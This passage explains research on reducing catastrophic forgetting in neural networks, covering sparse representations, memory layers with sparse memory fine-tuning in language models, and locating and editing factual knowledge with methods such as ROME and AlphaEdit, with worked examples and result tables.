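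The theory assumes an easier routing problem than routers often face. Every dataset contains a signal that identifies its task, and the same tasks keep coming back. If an entirely new kind of task arrived after the router had stopped updating, the router would not have been trained to direct its data. FlexOlmo's router can add entries without retraining the old ones, but each new entry must still direct the right tokens to its own expert rather than to experts it was never trained against.

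## Can sparse activity and sparse memory limit forgetting?

Masks and adapters keep tasks apart, but only if the system can identify the current task. Sparse activity doesn't require a task label, because the input itself determines which units are active. If each input activates only a few of a layer's units, two unrelated inputs will rarely activate the same ones, so training on one will mostly change weights that the other doesn't use. This can greatly reduce forgetting, but only if different inputs activate different units, which sparsity alone doesn't ensure.

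### How much overlap sparsity removes

Suppose each input activates a random 5% of a layer's 1,000 units. Each input then uses 50 units, and two inputs share an average of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5. If each input activates 50% instead, it uses 500 units, and two inputs share an average of 250.

Sparsity reduces the damage only tenfold, even though the overlap is a hundred times smaller, because a network with fewer active units needs larger weight changes to correct an answer. If every active unit has an activity of 1, the number of shared units is the dot product of the two representations, which determines interference as in the two-weight network. Correcting the new answer by 1 moves the old answer by 2.5/50 = 0.05 in the sparse layer and by 250/500 = 0.5 in the dense one.

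A task also contains many inputs, and if 20 of them each activated 50 random units, together they would use about 640 of the 1,000. Sparsity therefore separates two tasks only if inputs tend to share units within a task but not across tasks.

### Activation sharpening

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, proposed making representations sparser to reduce forgetting. To measure the activation overlap of two patterns, he took the smaller of the two activities for each unit and averaged the results. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3.

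His method, activation sharpening, makes the k most active hidden units slightly more active and the rest slightly less:

- new activity = A + α(1 − A) for the k most active units
- new activity = A − αA for the others

With α = 0.2, an activity of 0.6 rises to 0.68 if the unit is among the k most active, and an activity of 0.5 falls to 0.4 if it isn't. The method then treats the difference between the old and new activity as an error and adjusts the weights leading into the hidden layer, so that the network gradually learns to produce the sharper pattern.

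French taught a network with eight hidden units 11 associations, then one more, and measured how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the first 11. The ordinary network needed 330 on average. Sharpening one unit reduced this to 81 and sharpening two reduced it to 53, but with four units the benefit almost disappeared. The number of available patterns may explain why two units worked best. Eight units can form only eight patterns with one unit active, too few for 11 associations, but they can form 28 with two active.

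Sharpening failed on a larger problem, as French (1994) reported in *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations*. A network with ten hidden units learned to identify the party of 50 members of the US Congress from their votes. It then learned ten invented "mavericks", who voted with one party on six key issues but belonged to the other. The network often relearned the original members more slowly with sharpening than with ordinary training.

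The overlap measure had hidden the problem because it can give identical patterns a low score. If two patterns both have the same two of ten units fully active and the rest silent, their overlap is only 0.2. The voting network used the same few units for Democrats and Republicans, so changing those units' weights damaged both. French concluded that patterns need to be well separated as well as low in overlap. A different method pushed each new pattern away from the previous one when their answers differed. It spread activity over more units and cut relearning time by more than half.

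### Sparse distributed memory

Sparse distributed memory, which Pentti Kanerva described in 1988, gives different inputs different storage locations. French describes a typical version with a million locations, each with a random address of 1,000 bits. To store a pattern, the memory selects the roughly 1,000 locations whose addresses differ from the pattern's in at most 450 bits. Each location has a counter for every bit, which goes up by 1 if the pattern's bit is 1 and down by 1 if it is 0. Two unrelated patterns share about one location (a million × 0.001 × 0.001). The memory fills up at somewhat fewer than 100,000 patterns, and new patterns then damage old ones and aren't stored reliably themselves.

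In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) built a trainable network on this principle. Its hidden layer keeps only the k most active units on and subtracts the activity of the next most active unit from each of them. With k = 2, activities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 become 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0. Units at zero receive no gradient, so an input trains only the units that respond to it most strongly.

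The network scales every input and every unit's incoming weight vector to length 1, and gives the units no biases, so that different inputs select different units. No unit can then be selected for every input just because its weights are large. All the units are active early in training, and k, the number of active units, falls gradually to its final value. Without this phase, some units would never become active and so would never learn.

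The test used CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each. The network had to choose among all ten classes without a task label or replay. A frozen network first converted each picture into 256 numbers, and the sparse layer had already trained on ImageNet pictures converted in the same way. The table shows the final accuracy with 10,000 hidden units, of which the sparse network kept ten active at a time.

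| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 21 |
| EWC | 65 |
| Sparse network | 71 |
| FlyModel, based on a fruit fly's brain circuit | 82 |
| Sparse network with EWC | 86 |
| Ordinary network, all classes together | 93 |

EWC did far better here than in the earlier tests on digits, where it did no better than ordinary training. Bricken and colleagues credit careful tuning, including a change to the network's output that keeps gradients from vanishing. EWC and sparsity also complement each other, because sparsity limits which units learn and EWC limits which of their weights can change.

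Removing individual parts of the design eliminated most of the benefit. With 1,000 units and k = 10, the full version scored 63%, while simply keeping the ten most active units scored 29%. Without the length scaling, accuracy fell to 20% because a few units with large weights were selected for almost every input. Every task then overwrote the same units, much as in French's voting network.

The choice of optimiser mattered nearly as much. Plain gradient descent gave the 63%, and Adam, a popular variant, gave 23%. Adam uses momentum, so each update also includes a fading average of earlier ones. With a momentum factor of 0.9, a single gradient of size 1 later produces updates of 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 9. The weights of a unit that has become inactive therefore keep moving in an outdated direction. Adam also divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. That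 measure shrinks while the unit is inactive for a long time, so the first updates afterwards are too large.

Greater sparsity (a smaller k) generally reduced forgetting but lowered accuracy on ImageNet. The method also needed stable inputs. When the researchers trained the image-processing layers together with the sparse layer, many units stopped responding to any input and the network could not learn continually.

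### Memory layers in language models

Memory layers apply the same principle to language models on a much larger scale. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced some of a transformer's feedforward networks with a large table. Each slot in the table has a key and a value, both of which are lists of trainable numbers. For each token, the layer:

1. computes a query q from the token's activity;
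2. finds the k slots whose keys have the largest dot products with q;
3. turns those dot products into positive weights s that add up to 1;
4. outputs the weighted sum of the slots' values, Σ sᵢvᵢ, after a further step that adjusts it to the input.

If k = 2 and the dot products are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.73v₁ + 0.27v₂.

Comparing a query with a million keys would be slow, so the layer builds each key from two halves. About 1,000 first halves and 1,000 second halves combine into a million keys, so the layer compares the query with only about 2,000 half-keys.

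If training changes only the values, the effect on an old input x of training on a new input x′ is proportional to

Σ sᵢ(x)·sᵢ(x′),

where the sum covers the slots that both inputs read and training may change. (This ignores the adjustment in step 4.) The sum is zero if the two inputs share no trainable slots.

### Choosing which slots to train

Reading few slots is not enough to prevent forgetting, because some slots serve almost every text. They may help with grammar, for instance. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, therefore trained only slots that the new data used heavily and ordinary text used rarely. They scored slot i by

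score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] · log[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)],

where c(i) is the number of times the current batch of examples reads the slot. N is the number of background batches, here 1,000 batches of general web text, and nᵢ is the number of those that read the slot at least once. Search engines use the same formula, TF-IDF, to find the words that distinguish one document from others.

Suppose a batch makes 10,000 reads. Slot A gets 200 of them, but every background batch reads it too, so its score is 0.02 × log(1) = 0. Slot B gets only 50 reads, but just nine background batches use it, so its score is 0.005 × log(1001/10) = 0.023. At each step, the method updates only the values of the highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model, so it trains slot B and not slot A.

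The experiment used models with 1.3 billion weights. One of them was pretrained with a memory layer of a million slots in place of the feedforward network in the 12th of its 22 layers. For every token, the memory layer made four lookups of 32 slots each. The researchers turned 1,000 quiz questions from the TriviaQA collection into statements and taught them to the model one at a time, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single statement. They updated 500 slots per step.

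"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions separate from the facts being learned, and scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one. When the methods had learned the new facts equally well, the score had fallen by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. LoRA also trains relatively few parameters, but they affect every input.

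The memory layer alone did not provide this protection. When the researchers fine-tuned all the model's weights, it forgot heavily. Training every slot that a batch read also caused more forgetting than training only the 500 highest-scoring slots, and did not clearly improve learning. When the researchers chose slots by how often the batch read them, without the background comparison, the model learned a similar amount but forgot more. With only 50 slots per step, the model also learned less under this simpler rule.

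The background text has to represent what the model should keep. When Lin and colleagues used the TriviaQA questions themselves as the background, the model forgot much more. NaturalQuestions worked about as well as web text.

They also examined where individual facts were stored. For a typical fact, the question and all the training paraphrases shared 100 to 500 slots, which the model often read at the names of people or things. The scoring rule tended to select slots read at the same places in the text, even though the question was not part of its input. For two of the three facts shown in detail, training 25 slots was enough for a correct answer. This is evidence that those slots were sufficient to add the fact to a frozen model, but many other layers still had to interpret the question and produce the answer.

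### The effect of the optimiser

Lin and colleagues chose the best optimiser for each method in their main comparison. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, for full fine-tuning and LoRA, and plain gradient descent for sparse memory. When all three methods used AdamW, sparse memory still forgot less than the other two, and switching it to plain gradient descent reduced forgetting further.

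The optimiser doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the other methods still did poorly with plain gradient descent. The table shows their scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training with plain gradient descent | New facts | NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, lowest learning rate | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Full fine-tuning, setting that learned most | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| LoRA, lowest learning rate | 0.36 | 0.14 |
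| LoRA, setting that learned most | 0.58 | 0.09 |

Sparse memory scored above 0.7 on the new facts. Its sensitivity to the optimiser fits what Bricken and colleagues found about momentum. Under AdamW, momentum and weight decay can still change a slot even when its gradient is set to zero.

### Adding memory to an existing model

Most language models have no memory layer, so two follow-ups by the same four researchers tried adding memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a released model with half a billion weights. In the first, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced the feedforward networks in three layers with memory. They trained the memory on general conversations to repair the damage, then taught the model new facts. The model learned faster with sparse training than with full fine-tuning and kept more of its mathematical ability. This supports the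 original finding, but the paper reports its results only as curves, gives no results for LoRA and describes parts of its setup inconsistently.

It also introduced another way to score slots, based on the KL divergence:

score(i) = p(i) · log[p(i) / b(i)],

where p(i) is the slot's share of the current batch's reads and b(i) is its share of background use. The two rules can disagree about a slot that every background batch reads. If it accounts for 2% of the current reads and 0.1% of background use, its KL score is 0.02 × log(20) = 0.06, while its TF-IDF score is zero. Neither rule was consistently better. TF-IDF preserved NaturalQuestions better when the model learned from TriviaQA, and the KL rule worked better with another set of questions, SimpleQA.

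The second follow-up shows the trade-off more clearly. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on 60,000 four-option medical exam questions. They compared replacing three feedforward networks with memory against keeping those networks and adding memory beside them. The table shows accuracy in percent and perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia text.

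| Model | Medical exam | TriviaQA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Memory instead of feedforward networks, KL rule | 35.4 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| Memory beside feedforward networks, TF-IDF | 34.6 | 25.5 | 12.8 |
| Memory beside feedforward networks, KL rule | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.9 |

Adding memory again caused very little forgetting, but the model learned less. The best of the low-forgetting versions gained 2.5 points on the medical exam, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. With TF-IDF, the original selection rule, the simplest version learned almost nothing. When training could also adjust how strongly the memory affected the model, the TF-IDF version also gained 2.5 points, with slightly more forgetting.

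Several differences between the studies could explain why Lin and colleagues saw no loss of learning. The memory in their model had been there throughout pretraining and was about 20 times as large as the three added tables together. Their task was also to memorise separate facts, while a medical exam may require changes to how the model combines facts.

The medical experiment doesn't show that selecting slots reduced the forgetting. The original weights stayed frozen and the added memory had a small initial influence, so training every slot might have preserved old abilities too. Gupta and colleagues did not test this. They also tried only one setting of LoRA, and a LoRA model whose training stopped at a gain of 2.5 points would probably have forgotten less than the one in the table.

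### What the selection rule leaves unprotected

The TF-IDF rule protects widely used slots much better than rarely used ones. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that none of them reads gets a factor of log(1001) = 6.9, and a slot that one batch reads gets log(1001/2) = 6.2, only a tenth less. If the second slot holds part of an obscure fact, the rule gives that fact almost no protection. Lin and colleagues suggest that fully preserving question answering might require giving more weight to slots that any earlier question uses.

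Longer sequences would also test the method harder, because overlap between facts accumulates. If each new fact changed 500 random slots out of a million, two facts would share only 0.25 slots on average. But after 1,000 facts, later training would have changed about 39% of the first fact's slots again, and after 10,000 facts more than 99%. These figures don't predict how much the model would forget, since real slot choices aren't random and a fact may survive changes to some of its slots. Still, success with 1,000 facts doesn't show that the method would work with a million.

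Other designs have run for longer. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes MemoryLLM, which could still recall newly added text after 650,000 updates. But it makes room by replacing old slots at random, so its older contents gradually disappear.

Most of the memory-layer experiments taught models facts, which a system could also look up in an external store of text. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing reasoning and coding next. Mixture-of-experts models, which are sparse on a coarser scale, have been tested on a wider range of material. In *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, Chu, Pai and Ma (2026) trained models separately on books, mathematics, code and German. A dense model forgot 21% more than a mixture-of-experts model that learned about as much. Replay had a larger effect. When a quarter of the training text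 came from the original data, forgetting fell by about 70% in both models.

### The value of shared units

French pointed out that a look-up table has no overlap between its entries and never forgets, but it also can't generalise. A network that has learned about dogs can learn about wolves quickly because the two activate many of the same units. Separating them completely would protect what the network learned about dogs, but it would no longer help the network learn about wolves.

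Some ways of making a network sparse harm generalisation more than others. At a 1993 workshop that French summarised in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky argued that sharpening can reduce forgetting without harming generalisation, but that making each unit respond to a narrower range of inputs does harm it. French disagreed about sharpening the following year, arguing that a network with few possible hidden patterns can no longer distinguish some inputs.

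Language models seem to need both dense layers and sparse memory layers. Berges and colleagues found that performance improved as they replaced up to three feedforward networks with memory layers that shared one table, then declined as they replaced more. Sparse memory fine-tuning freezes the remaining dense layers, so the model can use its existing shared skills to interpret new facts but can't improve those skills.

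## Does knowing where a fact is stored make it safer to change?

Fact editing directly tests whether knowing which weights hold a fact helps researchers change it without altering other facts. An edit often works just as well in a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact, and long series of edits can ruin a model. Controlling the direction and size of each change has helped more reliably than looking for a better place to make it.

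### Tracing a fact through the model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, located facts by causal tracing, a form of denoising. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should be followed by "Seattle", they ran the model three times:

1. The clean run records the activity for every token in every layer.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the input embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
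3. The restoration run repeats the corrupted run but puts back the clean activity for one token in one layer.

The tracing effect is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second run and the third. Meng and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of them. The feedforward networks contributed far more to this recovery than attention did.

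"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that feedforward networks in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about the subject of a prompt, and that attention later carries the answer to the end of the prompt. It also conjectures that any of these layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Writing one fact into one layer

Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the second weight matrix of a feedforward network as a memory. The matrix W receives a "key" k, which represents the subject, and returns a "value" Wk, which carries information about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works as follows:

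1. The user picks a layer from the average tracing results. In GPT-J, which has six billion weights, the default is layer 6.
2. ROME computes the subject's key k* by averaging the activity at its last token over 50 short random contexts.
3. Gradient descent finds a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
4. ROME changes W so that it returns v* when it receives k*.

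The last step uses the formula

W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

where C is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys from Wikipedia text. It records how heavily other keys use each direction, and multiplying by C⁻¹ steers the edit away from the busy ones. Suppose the new key is (1, 1), and C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so other keys lie mostly along the first direction. Without C, the output for an old key of (1, 0) would shift by 50% of the intended change. With C, it shifts by about 1%.

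Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table shows results for GPT-2 XL, edited one fact at a time. The first two columns give the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the new answer to the original one. The last column gives the percentage in which it still preferred the true answer for a similar subject, such as another physicist.

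| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME at every layer and token position and found that it worked best at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Causal tracing had pointed to the same region, so the paper took this result as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

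### Tracing does not predict where edits work

Two averages can agree even when the individual facts behind them don't. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared tracing with editing fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. They scored an edit by

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

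where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.75.

At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, well away from the layers that ROME and similar methods normally edit.

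The 94.7% should be interpreted cautiously because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation probably comes from its failure at that layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored edits on paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods.

They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location might seem more useful. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation, on an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to produce the right answer despite noise in the subject. Even on that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

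The layer that stores a fact may not be the best one to edit, because every layer adds its output to a shared total. Suppose layer 15 adds 3 points to the score for "Seattle". If an edit makes layer 6 add 5 points to "Paris", the answer can change even though layer 6 never stored the fact and layer 15 still does. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They don't think this fully explains the result, since later layers depend on getting the right kind of input from earlier ones. They also say tracing showed that the subject's last token is important, and ROME does work best when applied at that token.

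*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) goes further by adding associations that the model never had, so there was no stored association to locate. It links randomly chosen pairs of common tokens, and the edit works at every depth measured, including the first layer.

The traced location can also depend on how the fact is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower's location led to layers 12, 16 and 20. These are only a few examples, but they suggest tracing can't reliably assign a fact to a single layer.

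Tracing results match editing success more closely in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. In one, LLaDA, edits worked better in layers where the tracing effect was stronger (a correlation of 0.98). In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. These correlations compare layers, so they don't contradict the finding that tracing fails to predict editing success for individual facts.

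Researchers still disagree about how to choose which layers to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients instead of tracing. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps tracing but edits several groups of layers, because GPT-J seemed to handle a rule's formula in early layers and instances of the rule in middle ones.

### What happens when edits accumulate

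A single successful edit is weak evidence that editing is safe, because a useful method would have to make thousands. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J repeatedly without restoring the original weights between edits. Each edit concerned a different subject.

With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the model gradually forgot earlier edits and gave more wrong answers about similar subjects. After 100 to 1,000 edits, it suddenly lost most of the earlier edits, could no longer be edited successfully, and failed at ordinary tasks such as judging sentiment. With MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers, GPT-J lasted about 1,400 edits before collapsing and forgot roughly a third as many facts.

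Fine-tuning the same layer that ROME edited made the model forget earlier edits much faster than ROME did, though without a sudden collapse. Both methods changed the same layer, so the difference must come from how they changed the weights.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli traced ROME's collapse to "disabling edits", single edits that could cripple even a fresh model. These moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that the cause was a fault in the software, not a fundamental limitation of ROME as they had thought. The code computed the subject's key in two different ways and used both versions in the same formula. The formula divides by k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, which is always positive when both keys are the same but can be close to zero when they differ, making the change to the weights enormous.

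*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) independently found the same cause. In one model, the most damaging edit raised perplexity to about 26,000 with the original code and to 71 with consistent keys. The bug explains why one edit could destroy a model, but not the gradual forgetting that came before.

### Interference between facts

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, attribute the gradual damage to overlapping keys. Under ROME's formula, a series of edits changes the output for an old fact j by

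Σ p(kᵢ, kⱼ)·δᵢ, with p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ,

where the sum covers the edits, kᵢ is the key for edit i, and δᵢ is the change in output that the edit was meant to make. This is the overlap from the two-weight network again, adjusted for how heavily other keys use each direction. If p is 0, the edit leaves the old fact alone. If p is 1, the old fact receives the whole change.

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap p between 128 facts in models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. In every layer, most overlaps were close to zero but some were large. Larger models in the same family generally had less overlap. In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit there that changed one man's native language to French would also change the other's. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also had a p of 1.00.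 Even if such a fact were located perfectly, editing it in that layer would not be safe, because the layer gives both subjects the same key.

Hu and colleagues conclude that interference grows in proportion to the number of edits and eventually makes the model fail. That would be true if every edit pushed an old fact in the same direction, but if the directions varied at random, most of the interference would cancel. With overlaps of 0.01 and changes of size 1, the total interference after 10,000 edits would be 100 in the first case and about 1 in the second. The overlaps they measured average around zero, so some cancellation seems likely, though edits to related facts may still push in the same direction.

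The formula covers only the output of the edited matrix, so it can't detect the misaligned readouts that Masip and colleagues describe, in which later layers no longer decode that output correctly.

### Keeping edits away from other facts

If overlap causes the damage, an editor can restrict each change to directions that other facts don't use. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀. They then build a projection P that keeps only the directions these keys leave unused, and replace an edit Δ with ΔP. Since

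ΔPK₀ = 0,

the matrix returns the same values as before for all the protected keys. Gradient projection memory protects old image tasks in much the same way.

Suppose the protected key is (1, 0) and the new fact's key is (0.6, 0.8). If C is ignored, ROME would shift the protected output by 60% of the intended change. AlphaEdit can use only the second direction, so the protected output doesn't move. But the edit has to be stronger along that direction, and an unprotected key of (0, 1) now shifts by 125% of the intended change instead of 80%. (This leaves out a term that limits the size of the edit.)

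With so many facts, almost every direction is used at least slightly. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if the protected keys use it very little, which makes the guarantee approximate in practice.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the edited prompts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. With AlphaEdit, the model kept its general abilities through 3,000 edits. But accuracy on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so many neighbouring facts still changed. Adding AlphaEdit's projection to other editing methods also improved them. This is good evidence that the projection itself helps, since it changes how those methods write a fact and not where they write it.

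### Thousands of edits later

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the main editing scores at 2,000 edits and then extended the test to 10,000. The table shows the percentage of edited prompts for which each model preferred the new answer to the original.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
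| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |

The test compares only two answers, so a model that had lost all relevant knowledge would score about 50%. All four models scored near that level after 5,000 edits. GPT-J's later recovery is hard to explain, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real or a fault in the evaluation.

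General abilities also declined, at least in models that had them before editing. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. After only 2,000 edits, edited models wrote incoherent text, even though they had excellent scores on the edited facts, which were tested by whether the model preferred the right answer in a two-way comparison. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or the software was responsible.

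AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 but poorly on Gemma-2, which rescales the output of each feedforward network. This rescaling may break AlphaEdit's assumption that an edit simply adds to the running total. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that model scored near chance before editing, so the test may not have worked.

Other methods have allowed more edits before the model degrades. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, made 10,000 edits without reducing performance on other tasks. They found that earlier methods fitted each new fact too closely and made the edited matrix grow in magnitude, which gave its layer too much influence over the running total. Their method stops the fitting early and limits the growth. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports stable results on Llama 3 8B through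 15,000 edits.

More realistic tests give lower scores. *EtCon* (2025) introduces a method that follows each edit with reinforcement learning. On such tests, it averaged 44% to 57% across two models and three sets of facts, while the next-best method averaged 12% to 40%. High scores on the older tests may therefore be a poor guide to how well an edited model answers ordinary questions.

### Located parts compared with random ones

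Beyond fact editing, many methods train or protect a small set of parts that seem important for a task. Researchers then compare the results with full fine-tuning. But changing less of a network may reduce forgetting regardless of which parts change. To show that location matters, researchers need a control that changes the same number of randomly chosen parts.

Some experiments test this by also making edits without first locating the fact, and the results differ. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) edits individual units it identifies as important for a fact. When the units were chosen at random instead, the edits succeeded less often and were less useful for related questions. In the same tests, the editing method ROME performed only slightly worse without causal tracing. Locating units therefore seems to help more than tracing layers, though the comparison mainly measured whether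 the edits worked, not how much else the model forgot.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares editing the parts of a model found by causal tracing, the parts found by working out how the model recalls a fact, and random parts of the same size. It reports that edits based on how the model recalls the fact were more robust than edits based on tracing. This is the strongest argument for localisation, because it suggests that tracing failed by finding the wrong kind of place.

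In ordinary fine-tuning, training only a small share of the weights may be enough to reduce forgetting, even if they are chosen at random. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) taught a small language model to recognise digits written out as text. Training with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, lowered the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 19.9% to 14.2%. The model forgot less with a specially designed sparse method, but training a random selection of weights worked about as well. The paper calls this comparison inconclusive because it needs more runs and settings.

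*From Parameters to Data* (2026) trains about a tenth of a model's attention heads, chosen for their importance to the task, and freezes the feedforward networks. The model forgot much less than with full fine-tuning or LoRA. That comparison doesn't show whether the benefit came from which heads were trained or from how few were, but comparing with a random tenth would. Freezing a language model's bottom layers and holding its function vectors steady also reduced forgetting, but comparing these methods with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't show whether random layers or heads would have worked as well.

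The clearest support for protecting specific parts comes from Marchetta and colleagues' small student networks, where freezing the most important units worked much better than freezing random ones. In language models with memory layers, choosing slots to update that ordinary text rarely used also reduced forgetting compared with choosing by frequency alone. Both methods selected parts based partly on how much existing knowledge depended on them. Causal tracing for ROME covers only the fact to be changed, so it can't show which other facts an edit would damage.

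In an ordinary model, nobody knows the true location of a fact, so even a random control can't show whether a localisation method found it. Comparing two methods shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by assigning certain knowledge to specific weights before the model is trained on it. Researchers can then measure how many of those weights a localisation method finds, and whether finding them helps to remove the knowledge.
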